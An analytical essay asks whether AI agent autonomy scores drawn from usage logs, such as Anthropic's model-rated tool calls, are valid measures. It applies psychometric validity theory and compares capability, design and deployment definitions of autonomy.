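# Can Agent Autonomy Be Validly Measured from Deployment Data?

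## Autonomy scores and the meaning of validity

An autonomy score is a numerical rating of how independently an AI agent acted. A language model usually assigns it after reading a log of what the agent did. For a cryptocurrency trade, the log contains the agent's instructions, the conversation up to that point and the order itself. The model returns a number from 1 to 10, with higher numbers meaning that the agent appears to be operating more on its own and less on explicit human instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) scored nearly a million actions this way, and a group of cryptocurrency trades averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk.

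Nobody can look up the true autonomy of a trade to check whether 7.7 is the right score. The agent may have picked the coins and the timing itself, or it may have carried out a rule that a trader wrote in full an hour earlier. A person may check each order after it leaves the agent, and the log would not show that check. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades really went through, so the exchange may be a simulation. Psychologists have worked on the same problem since the 1950s, because they cannot look up a person's true anxiety or intelligence either. Most of the ideas needed to judge autonomy scores come from their work.

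### What the logs contain

Anthropic defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Each such action is a tool call. A turn is the agent's work from a user message until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A session is a linked series of turns. Some products offer an auto-approve setting, which lets the agent act without asking the user to confirm each action.

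The choice of unit matters because a trade, seen as a single tool call, may look much the same whether it is the first of the day or the thousandth made overnight with nobody watching. Whole sessions are easier to study where a company runs the product itself, as Anthropic does with its coding agent, Claude Code. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

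Such logs yield two kinds of data. Telemetry consists of facts that the software records automatically, such as how long a turn lasted, which actions the user approved, and how many lines of code changed. The other kind comes from a model rater, a language model prompted to assign scores or labels to logged interactions. Unlike the length of a turn, a rater's score, such as a 7 for a trade, is a judgment that someone has to check.

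### Constructs and reliability

Autonomy is a construct, an attribute that researchers infer from indicators because they cannot observe it directly. The classic treatment of constructs, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), uses hunger as an example. An experimenter can record exactly how long ago an animal last ate, but that time is not the same as the animal's hunger, because it leaves out factors such as how much energy the animal has spent. Turn duration has the same weakness as a measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, even though the user has given the agent just as much latitude.

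Cronbach and Meehl had attributes of people in mind. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, extended the idea in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He used "score" for any coding or summary of consistent behaviour and let scores describe situations, objects and institutions as well as people. A score in this sense can also describe an agent working in a particular product under a particular user.

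Reliability is the share of variation in a score that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. Classical test theory writes an observed score X as T + E. Here T is the average score that the same action would get over endless repetitions of the rating, and E is the deviation on one occasion. Then

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Low test-retest reliability is a bad sign whatever the construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) describe the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience. A statistical model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching ability rarely changes that fast.

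High reliability does not show that scores measure autonomy, because T includes whatever recurs, and a bias can recur too. Suppose that autonomy scores have a variance of 4, of which 1 is noise, 1 comes from real differences in autonomy, and 2 comes from a consistent habit of the rater, such as marking long logs higher. If the last two sources are unrelated, reliability is 3/4, even though autonomy accounts for only a quarter of the variance. Whether the scores can be interpreted as measures of autonomy is a question of validity, which is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a score.

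### How psychologists look for validity

When a trusted measure exists, researchers can validate a test by correlating it with that measure. Cronbach and Meehl wrote for cases where no existing measure is fully adequate. They proposed placing the construct in a "nomological network", a set of lawlike statements that connect it to other constructs and, directly or indirectly, to things people can observe. The network yields predictions that data can contradict.

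They illustrate this with an imaginary test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no further defence. But once someone calls X a measure of proneness to anxiety, they need more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition. Suppose the investigator then finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. These results support the anxiety interpretation. X also hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which counts against ambition.

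They also showed how to roughly bound the share of a score's variance that reflects the construct. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that takes some creativity, then creativity tentatively accounts for at least 36 per cent. Its share therefore lies between 36 and 84 per cent, a wide range but more informative than a verdict of "valid".

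Two of their warnings apply almost unchanged to agent logs. The first is that the criterion used to check a test may be no better than the test itself. They describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they see no reason to trust that rating over the test it was meant to check. Similarly, when human labellers read the same partial log as a model rater and agree with it, both may be responding to the same surface features. The second warning is that researchers who define a trait differently will disagree about whether a test measures it. If one researcher means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test works will persuade the first that it does not. In the same way, people who define autonomy differently will disagree about whether a study has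 validated a measure of it.

Messick described two ways a measure can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the measure leaves out part of the construct. An autonomy score based on single tool calls has this fault if it cannot account for human review that happens later. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct, as when weak reading lowers a student's score on a science test. Anthropic's label for the trading group begins with the word "autonomously". If operators use such words in their instructions and the rater reacts to them, scores will rise even when the agent has no more freedom to act. Messick thought that every assessment has both faults. He also conceded that what counts as irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to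 a test of the broader "mathematical power".

The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly by three American professional bodies, take a similarly unified view. On its *Testing Standards* page, one of these bodies, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), calls them the "gold standard" of guidance on testing. The *Standards* list five sources of evidence, which translate to autonomy scores roughly as follows.

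| Source of evidence | What to check in an autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Content | Whether the log and the rating prompt cover everything that the definition of autonomy includes |
| Response processes | Whether the rater arrives at its number by weighing the agent's latitude |
| Internal structure | Whether the components of autonomy rise and fall together, if the definition treats them as one thing |
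| Relations to other variables | Whether scores relate to other measures in the way the definition predicts |
| Consequences of testing | Whether using the scores brings the promised benefit, and whether any harm traces back to a fault in them |

The entry on response processes covers judges as well as test takers. The standard worry is that neat handwriting will sway an essay marker, and the same worry applies to a model used as a rater.

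Evidence from a measure's relations to other variables can be convergent or discriminant. Convergent evidence shows that different measures of the same construct agree. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not merely track a different construct. Convergent evidence is weak when the measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point to tools that predict reoffending. Several use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so they would probably agree with one another, and their agreement would hide the difference between arrests and crimes.

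### What it is that can be valid

The measurement theorist Michael Kane holds that people validate an interpretation and use of scores, not the test itself. He asks them to write out the whole chain of inferences from the raw performance to the decision and to test each link. If any link fails, so does the conclusion. For the trading agent, the chain might have four links. The first is that the rater's number is the one its instructions call for. The second is that another run or another rater would give about the same number. The third is that the logged trade is typical of how the agent works, including the parts the log leaves out. The fourth is that an agent with that much autonomy warrants the resulting decision, such as a rule that a person must sign off on large orders.

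Losses of validity at successive stages of measurement also compound. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives an example from agent testing in which three stages lose 30, 20 and 25 per cent of the valid signal, leaving at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42 per cent. Caban offers the multiplication as a heuristic rather than a theorem, and it assumes that the losses are independent.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues Mellenbergh and van Heerden think this whole tradition has made validity too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. In *Validity and Truth*, they say more simply that a test is valid if it is true that its scores measure the attribute. On this view, validity is a fact about the world, and evidence helps people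 discover that fact but is not part of it.

The causal condition suggests a practical experiment. Researchers could give an agent more latitude, keeping the task and the wording of the log as constant as possible, and see whether the score changes. They could then change the wording while keeping the latitude constant, and see whether the score stays the same. This design fits Cronbach and Meehl's preference for deliberate interventions over simple retesting.

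The existence condition is harder to meet, because autonomy may resemble socioeconomic status. A high income is more a part of high status than a result of it. Autonomy may similarly be a summary of how often the user checks, how much the instructions leave open and what the product permits. If so, it is hard to see what single attribute could cause the scores, though each component might still have its own valid measure. Kane's approach can accommodate such a summary if its users state what goes into it and what they infer from it. The two views therefore disagree about whether there is one thing called autonomy to measure, but they agree that a score is bad if it changes with the wording alone.

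### Validity theory in AI measurement

These ideas reached computing largely through work on fairness. Jacobs and Wallach argued that many harms from automated systems come from a mismatch between a construct and the measure used for it. In one of their cases, software that picks patients for extra medical care, many systems measured need by a patient's past costs. Black patients had less access to care than others with the same needs, so less had been spent on them, and only 18 per cent of the patients one system selected were Black. Jacobs and Wallach set out seven aspects of construct validity for catching such mismatches and insisted that validity is a matter of degree.

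Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to generative AI in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They separate four levels. For autonomy, the background concept is everything people might mean by an agent acting on its own. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which must explain how the concept "either causes or is defined by" things people can observe, so it allows for the summaries that are a problem for Borsboom's account. The measurement instruments include the rating prompt and the rule for averaging. The measurements are numbers such as 7.7. When developers skip the explicit definition, they build their choices about meaning into the instrument, where outsiders can hardly dispute them. Anthropic runs this risk because it uses "autonomy" informally and relies on its model's general judgment for the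 scores.

Others have since taken up the programme. Salaudeen and colleagues proposed a validity-centred framework for AI evaluation in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, cites it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applied Jacobs and Wallach's scheme to language models that act as judges, as model raters do.

Validation practice varies. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The correction matters because two raters who each mark nine actions in ten as "low autonomy" at random will still agree 82 per cent of the time. Caban picked the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field at large. By contrast, *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) psychometrically validates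 an instrument that uses a model as its scorer. For each of nine dimensions, the model has to supply six component judgments, excerpts of evidence, its reasoning and a confidence score. The paper studies cognition in language models, not autonomy, but such a record gives a critic much more to examine than a score alone.

### Five claims that an autonomy score might support

If validity belongs to an interpretation and a use, then whether autonomy scores are valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from them. We can distinguish five conclusions, ordered roughly by how much support they need. The order is only rough because a decision about one deployment can be justified without establishing a trend.

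1. Ranking actions. The trade involved more autonomy than a restaurant booking did. Only the order of the scores has to be right, and for the most part rather than always. Anthropic makes roughly this claim when it calls its scores "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements".

2. Comparing groups. Agents in finance act more autonomously than agents in customer service. Large samples average out random error, but not error that differs between the groups. Men and women both overstate their height on dating sites, and men do so by more, so no number of profiles will give the true difference. A comparison of averages also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 7 to 8.

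3. Showing a trend. Agents act more autonomously this year than last. This requires measurement invariance, the condition that the same score means the same thing across times, groups and products. Groups can at least face the same rater in the same week. Over a year the rater, the product and the users may all change.

4. Stating an absolute level. A score of 7.7 stands for a known amount of independence. Each point on the scale then needs a fixed meaning that does not depend on which other actions are in the sample. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for its levels and advises against reading single scores in this way.

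5. Deciding about one deployment. This trading agent needs a human to approve its orders. Nothing averages out here, so the error in the individual score has to be small near the cut-off, and someone has to show that acting on the score does good. Britain's Universal Credit system shows what a single case can suffer. It measured income over a rolling month, and when two monthly wages of £1,000 fell inside one window, it could count them as a monthly income of £2,000 and deny the claimant money they needed.

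## Rival definitions of agent autonomy

Researchers who measure the autonomy of AI agents define it differently, so an agent can rank high under one definition and low under another. Some define it as the hardest task an agent can finish without help. Others define it as how far developers have built the agent to work without its user. Anthropic holds that autonomy arises only in use, from the model, the user and the product together.

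### Autonomy as capability

The most explicit capability measure comes from Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They collected records of agents attempting benchmark tasks, which are standard test problems, and broke each attempt into a hierarchy of steps. A run of mouse clicks becomes a small step such as adjusting title fonts, and several small steps make up a larger one. The complexity k of a task is the number of smallest steps in it, and SR(k) is the agent's success rate at that complexity. For a required success rate H,

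autonomy = max {k | SR(k) ≥ H}

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 per cent of two-step tasks, 84 per cent of five-step tasks and 60 per cent of nine-step tasks. Its autonomy is 5 if H is 80 per cent and 9 if H is 50 per cent.

Wang and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent completes tasks "without direct human intervention", but their formula has no term for intervention. It measures competence, which is useful for deciding which tasks to hand over. The result is the same whether the agent's owner later lets it run unattended or approves every action.

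The measure also has two technical weaknesses. First, the formula returns the highest level at which the agent passes, even if it fails at an easier one. This could happen in practice, because agents in the study had trouble finding information and coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks. Second, the complexity scale is only roughly in order. When a language model compared tasks from adjacent levels, it judged the task from the higher level to be harder in 82.6 per cent of cases.

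*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Instead of a formula, it uses six levels adapted from the car industry's scale of driving automation. At A.1 the system can do a single task by itself. At A.3 it does most tasks but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight. The paper rates autonomy separately from efficacy (how much the agent can change its environment), goal complexity and generality, so each agent has a four-part profile.

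*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate agents, classes this scale as one based on task performance. That seems only half right, because each level combines how much the system can do with how closely a person supervises it, and an agent can be at different levels on the two. An agent that could do every task, but whose cautious owner stands ready to take over at any moment, belongs near the top by ability but at A.2 by supervision.

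### Autonomy as design

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers choose to design an agent to operate without its user. They name five levels after the user's role. To show that the agent's ability need not change between levels, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and ask the agent at each level to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

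| Level and user's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on demand. |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent divide the work. The user can edit the agent's part or take it over at any time. |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can comment but cannot take control. |
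| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, for instance at a login screen, or before a consequential step. |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read the activity log and switch the agent off. |

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

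An advantage of this definition is that evaluators can partly assess an agent before anyone uses it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, for example, proposes scoring the code that runs an agent. The definition is also used in practice. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

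The drawback is that people may not use a product as its developers intended. A user who approves everything without reading it turns a level 4 agent into something close to level 5, and Feng and colleagues worry about such rubber-stamping. It is also hard to separate autonomy from capability. Their proposed test looks for the least user involvement at which an agent still passes its tasks, so it would place a weak agent at a lower level than a strong one of identical design.

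Even the labels can mislead, because different scales can use the same word for different roles. Lassiter and Bent compare Feng's scale, which names the user's role, with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's. A "consultant" on the earlier scale is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, while on Feng's scale it is the person, and the agent leads.

### Autonomy as a feature of a deployment

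Anthropic calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", not a fixed property of a model or system. In its view, autonomy depends on the model's behaviour, how the user oversees the model and the product's design.

Claude Code usage provides some evidence for this view. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions they use it in over 40 per cent. The default settings, which require approval of each action, are the same for both groups. A measure of the model's ability, or of the product as shipped, would miss this difference.

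Anthropic declines to define autonomy formally but describes the two ends of the scale. An agent with minimal autonomy does only what a person explicitly requests, while one with high autonomy decides what to do and how to do it, with little or no human involvement. This description combines how much the agent decides with how much people take part, which can vary separately. A research assistant may choose its own questions while a supervisor reads every result, and a monitoring program may follow a fixed script with nobody watching. A rater using a single scale from 1 to 10 has to decide which of these two agents is more autonomous.

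In Anthropic's data, a group of routine system health checks averaged 8.0, slightly above the cryptocurrency trades. A health check seems to leave an agent little to decide. The rater may have given more weight to the absence of people, or the logs may have included some room for choice that the group's short description omits. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

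A more detailed rating prompt can have the same problem. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, uses a five-step label for how much control the person keeps, plus an option for conversations where the label does not apply. But the middle step describes a partnership "outperforming either alone", and the next describes an AI that needs human input to succeed. Both descriptions depend on what the AI could do under other conditions. A rater can tell from one conversation who made the decisions in it, but not how well the person or the AI would have done alone.

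### One agent under three definitions

A hypothetical trading agent, similar to the one behind the 7.7, shows most clearly how much the choice matters. It handles only short jobs, and its developers gave its owner no control except an off-switch. The owner wrote the trading rule himself and reads the log each evening. The table compares this agent with two others, and all the details are invented.

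| Agent | Capability: most steps at 80 per cent success | Design: Feng's level | Deployment: what happens in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 4 (third) | 5 (first) | Follows the owner's rule, with a daily check (second) |
| Coding | 12 (first) | 2 by default (third) | Chooses its own approach overnight on auto-approve (first) |
| Customer service | 7 (second) | 3 (second) | A member of staff rewrites each reply before it goes out (third) |

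The trading agent ranks third, first or second, depending on the definition. The disagreement is not due to measurement error, and a better rater would not remove it, so even a simple ranking needs a stated definition.

The design definition is also ambiguous when applied to the coding agent. Its developers chose a default that keeps the user closely involved, but they also built a setting that turns this off. Someone applying Feng's levels has to decide whether to rate the default, the most permissive setting or the setting this user chose. If they rate the user's setting, they are using a definition close to Anthropic's.

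### What the score is a property of

A capability score describes a model together with its framework, the software that lets the model take actions. On the few coding benchmarks where Wang and colleagues could make comparisons, results varied with both. A design level describes a product in a particular configuration. Autonomy in Anthropic's sense depends on the model, the product and the user together, and it may change within a few hours.

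In practice, researchers score whatever is visible in their logs. Anthropic scores single tool calls from its public API, which customers' own software uses to access its models, because it cannot reliably link API requests into sessions. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* labels whole conversations.

Averaging autonomy scores over tool calls can lead to a different conclusion than averaging them over agents. Suppose one coding agent makes 900 tool calls, each scoring 4, and ten reminder agents make 10 calls each, all scoring 8. The average call scores 4.4, while the average agent scores 7.6. Someone could report from the same data that agents act with moderate autonomy or that most agents are highly autonomous. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives extra weight to deployments with many calls, so its averages describe the volume of agent activity better than the population of agents.

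A claim about models requires comparing different models with the same users and the same product. If scores vary much more between users than between models, a rise in the average may only reflect a change in who uses the product.

### Whether autonomy causes the indicators or consists of them

Researchers who have settled on a definition and a unit may have several indicators of autonomy, such as the share of actions that run without approval, the time between user messages, and the share of decisions the agent makes itself. Two standard statistical models describe how such indicators relate to a construct, and they require different evidence.

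In a reflective model, the construct causes the indicators:

x_i = λ_i·η + ε_i

Here η is autonomy, x_i is an indicator, λ_i is how strongly autonomy affects that indicator, and ε_i is everything else that affects it. If the ε terms are unrelated to autonomy and to one another, and every variable is scaled to a variance of 1, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their λ values. With values of 0.8 and 0.7, it is 0.56. Four indicators give a stricter test, because the model then requires that

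r₁₂·r₃₄ = r₁₃·r₂₄ = r₁₄·r₂₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first two indicators, and so on. If the data depart from this by more than chance, a single common cause does not explain them. If the data fit, there may be a common cause, but it need not be autonomy. Long tasks, for instance, could both lengthen the gaps between user messages and make step-by-step approval impractical.

The reflective model suits Borsboom's requirement that the attribute cause the scores, but Anthropic's data on Claude Code fit the model poorly. Experienced users auto-approve more, which suggests more autonomy, but they also interrupt more, in around 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. If interruptions indicate low autonomy, the two indicators should move in opposite directions. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and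 stepping in. The data do not conclusively refute the model, because averages across levels of experience can hide a different pattern among individuals, and experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Still, they are a reason not to assume that one underlying quantity drives every indicator.

In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct:

η = Σγ_i·x_i + ζ

Each γ_i is a weight, and ζ is the part of autonomy that the chosen indicators leave out. Researchers often model socioeconomic status this way. The components need not correlate, so a low correlation between them doesn't count against the model. But leaving out a component changes what the score means, whereas in a reflective model it mostly reduces precision. Someone who uses a formative score therefore has to show that the list of components is complete enough and defend the weights. The weights have to come from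 a theory, a stated purpose or how well the total predicts something else, not from the correlations among the components.

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, built a score of this kind for supply chains. It has two components. The initiative rate, IR, is the share of tasks that the agent generated itself, and the consultation rate, CR, is the share for which it sought outside input. The Autonomy Score is

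AS = w₁·IR + w₂·(1 − CR)

with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. There is no ζ, so on this account autonomy simply is the weighted sum. Trumpler and colleagues let the weights depend on context, and a heavily regulated business might put more weight on decision control.

That flexibility makes it hard to compare scores from different organisations. One agent might generate 80 per cent of its tasks and consult on 60 per cent, while another generates 30 per cent and consults on 10 per cent. With equal weights, both score 0.60. The first agent leads by 0.72 to 0.42 if w₁ is 0.8, but the second leads by 0.78 to 0.48 if w₁ is 0.2.

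A score based on task counts also depends on how finely the agent divides its work. Suppose an agent receives three tasks, creates three more and consults on two of the six. If the share of tasks it created and the share it handled without consulting are weighted equally, it scores 0.58. If it splits the same work into 27 tasks of its own instead of three, and still consults on two, it scores 0.92. Unless dividing work into smaller tasks is part of autonomy, this difference is construct-irrelevant variance.

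Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 runs of the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each manage stock under uncertain demand. Language models played the companies. The researchers varied the prompt for one company at a time across five levels, from a user in full charge to a user who only observes. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, and the trends for the other two companies were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that autonomy is separate from capability.

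This is a rather indirect test of construct validity. The lack of a consistent link with cost is some evidence that the score does not merely track good performance, but a score made of noise would show no consistent link either. The relation between the prompts and the score is more informative, because the prompts changed how much latitude the agent had. Trumpler and colleagues intended the prompts to cover the whole range, yet scores averaged 0.83 and clustered near the top, which they attribute to the limited sensitivity of their set-up. The prompts may not have changed the agents' behaviour, or the change may not have affected the score.

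The simulated user also approved every request. This kept the user's responses consistent, but an agent could lose points for consulting someone who never changed a decision. The score counts requests for input, which is narrower than measuring outside control.

Trumpler's formula has these faults, but critics can inspect it and recompute it with other weights. Anthropic's rater also has to combine how much the agent decides with how much people take part, but it does so by general judgment, so nobody can state the weights or check that they stay the same across logs.

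### The older objection to levels

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had a similar argument long before language models. Their scales of automation go back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlled undersea equipment. In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to give up debating levels. It objected that levels draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator, and that they wrongly imply a vehicle can work at one level for an entire mission, when the division of labour may change from phase to phase.

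*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) took that report as its starting point. The first myth on its list is that autonomy has only one dimension. The paper distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, from self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. This distinction anticipates much of the present disagreement, since Wang's formula is mainly about self-sufficiency, while Feng and Anthropic are mainly concerned with self-directedness. A capable but tightly controlled agent is high in self-sufficiency and low in self-directedness, and Feng's unsupervised calculator is the reverse, so there is no good way to order them on a single scale.

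Other critics doubted the evidence behind levels of automation. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) restated his view that researchers need to describe how people respond to different levels before they can build detailed design frameworks on them. Jamieson and Skraaning went further in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, questioning the model's predictive value and challenging the belief that it helps people design or operate highly automated systems.

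Defenders can answer that the best-known model rates four functions separately instead of using a single scale. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with its own level. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied to Kaber that a model of the trade-offs between degrees of automation can meet some of his concerns if it is suitably simplified or elaborated.

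Kasirzadeh and Gabriel defend gradations on practical grounds, arguing that without them, rules may impose identical standards on very different agents. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a single six-level scale for AI systems that do research, provided that authors report capability, reliability, risk and several other qualities separately. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agents for chemistry, keeps levels but suggests also reporting the number of mandatory human checks divided by the number of consequential decisions, which can show differences between systems at the same level.

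These replies make a reasonable case for using levels as categories in a rule or a report, but a weaker one for using them as scores to be averaged. Scoring each tool call answers the complaint about missions, since the score can change as the work goes on, but not the complaint about dimensions. Suppose a trading agent gathers and analyses prices entirely alone, applies a rule its owner wrote, and waits for a person to release each order. A rater who scored the four functions separately might give 10, 10, 3 and 1, which average 6. An agent that scored 6 on every function would have the same average, even though only the trading agent needs a person to release each order. If the four scores usually rise and fall together in real logs, a single number loses little information. Anthropic could check whether they do by asking its rater for all four.

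## How usage logs become autonomy scores

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic produced autonomy scores in five steps. It drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. It showed each call, with the surrounding context, to its model Claude and asked for autonomy and risk scores from 1 to 10. It then grouped similar calls, dropped groups that were too small, and averaged the scores in each remaining group. Each step discards information, and some of these losses bias the averages in a predictable direction.

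### Sampling tool calls

The API serves thousands of customers, and Anthropic can see little of how they build their agents. One agent may be a single program that works through a list, while another may have a planner that hands jobs to several helpers, each sending its own requests. Anthropic treated each tool call as a separate observation rather than guess at these structures. This let it handle every customer the same way, but it could not see how the calls fit together.

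A rater who sees one call from an agent's overnight run may be able to tell how long the agent has been working, if the history goes back far enough. The rater cannot tell how much longer the agent will work, or whether the user will stop it a minute later. If autonomy means working for a long time unsupervised, it is a property of the whole run, so a rater cannot measure it from a single call.

The mean per call can change even when no agent's autonomy does, because agents that make more calls count for more. In the earlier example, the coding agent makes 900 calls at autonomy 4, and the ten reminder agents make 100 calls in total at 8. If an update lets the coding agent edit nine files in one call, it needs 100 calls instead of 900. The mean per call then rises from 4.4 to 6.0, although every agent works as independently as before. The mean per agent stays at 7.6. This could matter a good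 deal, because software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in the sample, and Anthropic gives repeated file edits as an example of overrepresented work.

The usual correction is to weight each call by one over the number of calls its deployment makes. To do this, Anthropic would have to know which calls belong to which deployment. It appears to know which customer sent each call, since it counts customers when deciding whether a group is large enough to publish. Weighting customers equally would be a rough substitute, because one customer may run many agents, but it would show whether a few heavy users drive the results.

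A million calls is also less evidence than it sounds, because calls from the same agent tend to resemble one another. Survey statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of calls, m is the number from each deployment, and ρ is the correlation between scores within a deployment. If each deployment supplied 100 calls and ρ were 0.5, the 998,481 calls would carry about as much information as 20,000 independent ones. That is plenty for an overall average, but estimates for small groups are less reliable. With the same ρ, 2,000 calls split evenly between five deployments would carry only about as much information as ten independent ones.

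In Claude Code, Anthropic can sample whole sessions instead. The sample in its June 2026 study averages about 1.7 sessions per person, so a few heavy users are less likely to dominate it. But the study includes only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. It excludes runs started by a script, such as a nightly check of new code. The main Claude Code figures from February also exclude these runs.

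Separating the two kinds of session is sensible because an interruption rate means little when nobody is there to interrupt. However, the missing sessions probably have the least human involvement. If programmers moved their routine work from interactive sessions to scripts, agents would be working more independently, but the average autonomy of the remaining interactive sessions might stay the same or even fall.

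### What the rater can see

For each call, Claude reads the conversation up to that point and the system prompt, which holds the customer's standing instructions to the agent. This record omits any human review that happens later in another program, so it can make agents seem more autonomous than they are.

A rater can also make the opposite error and report human involvement where there was none, because a log can contain a person's words when nobody is steering the agent. For example, an agent that screens forum posts reads messages written by people. When Anthropic checked Claude's ratings by hand, it found that Claude sometimes made this error. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, including its finding that 73 per cent of calls appear to have a human in the loop. But the log doesn't show people who review the agent's work in other programs. Counting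 them would raise the total, so the true share could be higher or lower than 73 per cent.

Anthropic's rater also does not distinguish tests from real use, and the two can look very similar. In τ-Bench, an airline benchmark examined in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a customer, and the agent under test looks up bookings and makes changes in a simulated database. If someone ran this test through Anthropic's API, the log could easily look like a record of a customer-service agent talking to a person.

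It is unclear whether tests raise or lower the average autonomy score. A simulated customer adds simulated human involvement, which should lower the score. But the highest average that Anthropic lists, 8.3, is for a group of calls described as red teaming, or staged attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Removing the tests might therefore raise scores in customer service and lower them in security.

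### Two questions about autonomy

Anthropic describes only the two ends of each scale in the study itself and gives the full wording of the February prompts in an appendix. At the low end of the autonomy scale, the agent "appears to be following explicit human instructions". On the risk scale, 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm.

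Between the ends of the scale, Claude uses its own judgment. Anthropic left the criteria for each level open so that the rater can take account of considerations nobody anticipated, but this means there is no rule to check a score against. If the prompt said to give at least 5 whenever the agent chose between several courses of action, a critic could call a 4 for such a log a mistake. Without such a rule, two raters can give the same log a 5 and a 7, and neither is clearly wrong.

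Anthropic also let Claude decline to answer by choosing options such as "not inferable". If Claude declines mostly when a log contains little context, the averages will tend to describe agents whose logs contain plenty of it.

A month earlier, Anthropic's economists had also scored what they called autonomy, but to answer a different question. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) used it as one of several basic measures of how people use Claude. Their prompts are in an online appendix on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

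| | January 2026 index | February 2026 API study |
|---|---|---|
| What the item is about | How far the user delegates decisions to Claude | How independently of human instructions the agent appears to operate |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Unit | One conversation in the Claude.ai chat app, or one prompt and response from the API | One tool call |
| Context | The conversation, or the single API exchange | The system prompt and the conversation up to the call |
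| Sample | 1 million conversations and 1 million API exchanges from 13 to 20 November 2025 | 998,481 calls from late 2025 to early 2026 |

Appel and colleagues illustrate their item with a request to translate a paragraph into French. They count the request as highly automated because the user hands over the whole job, but rate its autonomy as low because Claude has little to decide. The translation would probably also score low on the February question, since Claude is doing what a person explicitly asked.

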